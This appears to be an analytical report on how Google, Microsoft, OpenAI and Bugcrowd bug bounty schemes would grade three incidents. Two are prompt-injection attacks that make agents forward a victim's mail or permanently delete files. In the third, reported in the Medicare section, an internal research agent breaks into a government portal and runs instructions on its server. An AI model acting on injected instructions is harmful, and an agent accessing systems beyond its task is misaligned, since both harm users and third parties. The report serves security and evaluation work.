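| A, OpenAI | Yes | No public scale | Up to $7,500 | Does it belong in the Security program? |
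| A, Bugcrowd | Yes | P1 | Set by the customer | Is this a leak between tenants? |
| B, Google | Probably | S1 (rogue action) | Up to $20,000 | Does the approval excuse the deletion? |
| B, Microsoft | Probably | Important | $4,000 to $10,000 | Is one approval an "extensive" user action? |
| B, OpenAI | No | None | $0 | Does it deserve an exception? |
| B, Bugcrowd | Yes | No default, probably P4 | Set by the customer | Which general definition fits? |
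| C, Google | No | None | $0 | Almost none |
| C, Microsoft | Probably not | None | $0 | Should Microsoft grade an unlisted problem? |
| C, OpenAI | No, because the agent was internal | None | $0 (up to $7,500 for a released product) | Was the harm "material"? |
| C, Bugcrowd | Up to the customer | No entry | Set by the customer | Is it a vulnerability at all? |

### Incident A: the forwarded mail

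Google's scheme classes this attack as a leak (S2). However, the attack closely resembles the email-summary example in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, and that example could also count as a rogue action. The panel could therefore choose S1, which would raise the maximum to $20,000. The 80 percent success rate doesn't change either maximum.

Under Microsoft's scheme, the flaw is Critical because the attacker took another user's data without the victim clicking anything. The payment is harder to predict and could range from $8,000 for inference manipulation to $20,000 for command injection.

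OpenAI requires a hijack to work at least half the time. This one worked in eight of ten attempts, which is good evidence that it meets the requirement, since an attack with a true success rate of 40 percent would do that well only about 1 percent of the time. The reviewer then judges severity, but OpenAI has published no scale for it. If staff moved the report to the Security program and rated it critical there, the maximum reward would be $30,000.

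Bugcrowd's closest entry is a leak of personal data between tenants, which is rated P1. A strict reviewer could decide that entry doesn't apply, because the stranger may not be a customer of the same service. The incident would then rate about P3 under the general definitions, or P1 if the stolen mail contains a password or key.

### Incident B: the deleted files

Permanent deletion changes the victim's data, and losing the files should count as a clear security impact. That makes B a rogue action at Google. The user's approval probably doesn't change this, since SecurityWeek's summary of the categories mentions approval only for leaks, and the definition of S1 that TechRadar quotes doesn't mention it.

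The panel could still reduce the award. Google's older abuse rules reserved the right to pay less for attacks that need "unusual user interaction", and it may still apply that reasoning. Approving one request is hardly unusual when the assistant routinely asks for approval. A panel would probably care more about whether the request's wording gave the user a fair chance to refuse, as "Permanently delete 214 files?" does and "Tidy up this folder?" does not.

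Microsoft would count the approval as one click, whatever the approval request said. It would grade the deletion Important if it accepted that deleting files is a "privileged action". The reward would then be $4,000 for inference manipulation or $10,000 for command injection. If the reviewer decided that an approval dialog was an extensive user action, the researcher would get nothing.

The low success rate could also hurt the report at Microsoft, even though Microsoft has no minimum rate. A reviewer who tried the attack three times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time (0.7³ ≈ 34 percent), and might then conclude that it didn't work. Microsoft also allows for "ease of exploitation" in grading, so the reviewer might instead lower the grade to Moderate, which pays $1,000 for inference manipulation.

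At OpenAI, three successes in ten runs are too few. The result isn't conclusive, because an attack that works half the time would succeed three times or fewer in about 17 percent of ten-run tests. The researcher could ask for more runs or improve the document.

Incident B might also qualify under two other OpenAI rules, though both are doubtful. The first accepts "potentially harmful" agent actions without a minimum success rate, but only if they are not already listed, and hijacks are listed. Under the second, OpenAI considers flaws outside its categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Incident B has an obvious fix, making the agent move files to a recoverable trash folder. But OpenAI could reasonably answer that a hijack with a low success rate is inside the hijacking category and fails its test.

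Bugcrowd's former entry for excessive agency would have fit fairly well. Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* describes the entry as covering the manipulation of a model into doing "other unexpected tasks". Under the general definitions, a flaw that affects single users and needs their participation is a P4. A reviewer would have good reason to rate this incident as more severe, but has no entry to cite.

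### Incident C: the Medicare portal

OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine using the internet, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of June 19, it retrieved public and non-public files from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

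The agent had found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patient records, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

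This incident involved two separate failures. The portal had a conventional security flaw, which any outsider might have found, and the agent broke into somebody else's system to finish a research task. A bounty program for AI agents would be concerned with the agent's conduct.

Google would reject such a report. Its categories describe attacks, and it offers feedback buttons for alignment issues, which an internal agent doesn't have.

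Microsoft's entries for prompt injection also assume an attacker. Microsoft reserves the right to classify problems its table doesn't cover, so it could still grade this incident. But when it decides which content problems to investigate, it concentrates on finished, publicly available services rather than experimental or internal systems. If it treated agents the same way, it would set this incident aside.

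OpenAI's Safety program comes closest, because it accepts reports of harmful actions that no attacker caused. But its wording covers "an agentic OpenAI product", and this agent was not a product. If the public version of ChatGPT's agent had done the same thing, the report would probably be in scope for up to $7,500, and one well-documented run might be enough. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the harm was "plausible and material". OpenAI could point out that the portal held non-sensitive information, but the stronger argument is that an agent able to run instructions on a government server could plausibly have done much worse.

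Bugcrowd's AI category has no entry for an agent that exceeds its task. The portal's flaw would be easier to file because the taxonomy has a category for server-side injection.

### Who could have reported it?

An outside researcher could not have seen an internal agent at work. Services Australia was the only outsider with direct evidence, in its own server records, but it didn't notice the intrusion. If it had, it would still have needed to trace the traffic to OpenAI before reporting it to OpenAI's program. A researcher who found the portal's flaw independently could have told Services Australia about it without learning that an agent had used it.

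OpenAI staff had documented the breach by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips. The email described a "security vulnerability" in the portal and offered supporting evidence.

OpenAI's email was in effect a vulnerability report about its victim's software, and Services Australia handled it as one. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily inbox review, began checking it on the next working day and confirmed the flaw on September 15. That is a respectable pace for an ordinary bug report, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age.

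Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticized the delay and the use of a general mailbox. He ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offense, Coker reports. He was responding to the agent's conduct and OpenAI's handling of it, neither of which the vulnerability report was designed to grade.

### Why the rankings of A and B differ

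Google's maximum reward is $20,000 for the deleted files and $15,000 for the forwarded mail, while Microsoft, OpenAI and Bugcrowd all rank the mail first. Changing one fact about the incidents at a time shows which factor causes this difference in ranking.

- If both attacks were on a standard-tier product such as Jules, Google's maximum would be $15,000 for each. Its ranking therefore depends on the type of outcome, and only in flagship products.
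- If the deletion needed no approval, Microsoft would grade both attacks Critical. Its ranking depends on the click.
- If the deletion worked in eight of ten trials, OpenAI would accept both attacks, with the same maximum reward. Its ranking depends on reliability.
- If Bugcrowd added a P1 entry for destroying a user's data, the two would tie there. Its ranking depends on which outcomes have an entry.

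Google's older rules would have ranked the mail forwarding above the file deletion, the reverse of its current order. Forwarding mail without a click would probably have rated high for both impact and probability, worth up to $13,337. Google also considered how likely the victim was to discover the attack, and people tend to notice when their files are gone. With high impact but medium probability, the deletion would have earned between $3,133.70 and $5,000. The new table removed the probability scale, so being easy to discover no longer lowers the reward.

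CVSS, which Bugcrowd customers can also use, can rank either Incident A or Incident B higher. Incident A would score 7.5, as EchoLeak did at the NVD. Incident B gets about 2.8 points for ease of attack, since the user has to take part, and 5.2 for a high loss of integrity and availability. CVSS rounds the total, just over 8.0, up to 8.1. But a scorer who decides that a success rate of three in ten means high attack complexity would cut the ease-of-attack points to 1.6 and the score to 6.8, below Incident A's.

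### Which factors each program uses

The table covers the rules for agents and prompt injection, except where it mentions Bugcrowd's general definitions.

| Factor | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI (Safety) | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of outcome | Eight categories | One row for theft and actions; flaw type affects payment | One category for leaks and actions by hijacked agents | Entries for leaks and running code, not for most actions |
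| User interaction | Left to the panel | Decides the grade | Not stated | In the general definitions |
| Reliability | Not stated | Part of "ease of exploitation" | At least 50% for hijacks | Not stated |
| Product | Three tiers | Decides which bounty applies | Decides scope | Left to the customer |
| Report quality | Can raise the reward | Incomplete reports earn a tenth | Needed for the top reward | Not part of the rating |
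| Reversibility | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of victims | Not stated | Not stated | Only "at scale" on OpenAI's own site | In the general definitions and some entries |
| Harm to third parties | Not stated | Not stated | Possible under "potentially harmful action" | Not stated |

None of the four schemes includes reversibility. The closest criterion is persistence, which Google requires for some lesser categories, such as tampering with an assistant's memory or stopping a product from working. Persistence is how long an effect lasts if nobody intervenes, whereas reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. A planted memory, for example, may last for years but take seconds to delete. Google mentions neither for rogue actions, where the difference matters most. If the agent in Incident B had moved the files to a trash folder, in three of ten trials it would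 still have changed the victim's data after one approval. A reviewer might well pay less for that, but would have to justify the lower payment under a phrase such as "clear security impact".

Some schemes include the number of victims. Google's older rules included the size of the user base at risk, but its new table does not. Bugcrowd's general definitions separate flaws that affect several users from those that affect one, and its AI list makes a similar distinction for attacks that disable an application, but not for leaks. Incident C shows that the number may be unknown when someone has to assign a grade. According to the headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), three other government systems were potentially compromised, so Services Australia might have been one of four victims.

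Harm to third parties is the hardest kind to find in the schemes. Google's main categories concern the victim's account or data, and Microsoft's rows concern "another user", but Services Australia wasn't using OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's category for other harmful actions doesn't specify who must suffer the harm, so it could cover such a victim. Incident A harmed third parties too, because everyone who wrote to the mailbox's owner lost some privacy. None of the programs would raise the grade for that harm, although a reviewer could judge the stolen data more sensitive because it includes their messages.

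### Could an agent evaluation borrow the tiers?

Developers also test agents themselves, and they need some way to decide which failures matter. Anthropic has published how often attacks succeed in its browser tests. Nassi and colleagues graded the harm in their calendar study, but using a method from car security. Neither used a bounty program's tiers.

A success rate alone doesn't measure how much harm an attack does, so an evaluator could borrow bug bounty rewards and multiply each attack's success rate by the reward for its outcome. With Google's flagship maximums, Incident A would score 0.8 × $15,000 = $12,000 per attempt and Incident B 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000, so A would look twice as bad. With Microsoft's rewards for inference manipulation, the scores would be $6,400 and $1,200, and A would look more than five times as bad. An evaluator who adopted OpenAI's threshold would exclude B.

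Microsoft's tiers would also count the same protection twice if the test included simulated users who sometimes refuse the agent's request. Their refusals already lower B's success rate, and grading B Important because it needs an approval would count that protection again. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to measure success only among users who approve, or ignore the approval when choosing the tier.

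Incident C would score zero under Google's or Microsoft's tiers however often it happened, so a test for agents that exceed their tasks would need its own scale. A safer design is to separately record the outcome, the approvals, the success rate, the number of people affected and whether the damage could be undone. Anyone could then apply a bounty's tiers to those results and see how much the ranking of agents changes under another company's rules.
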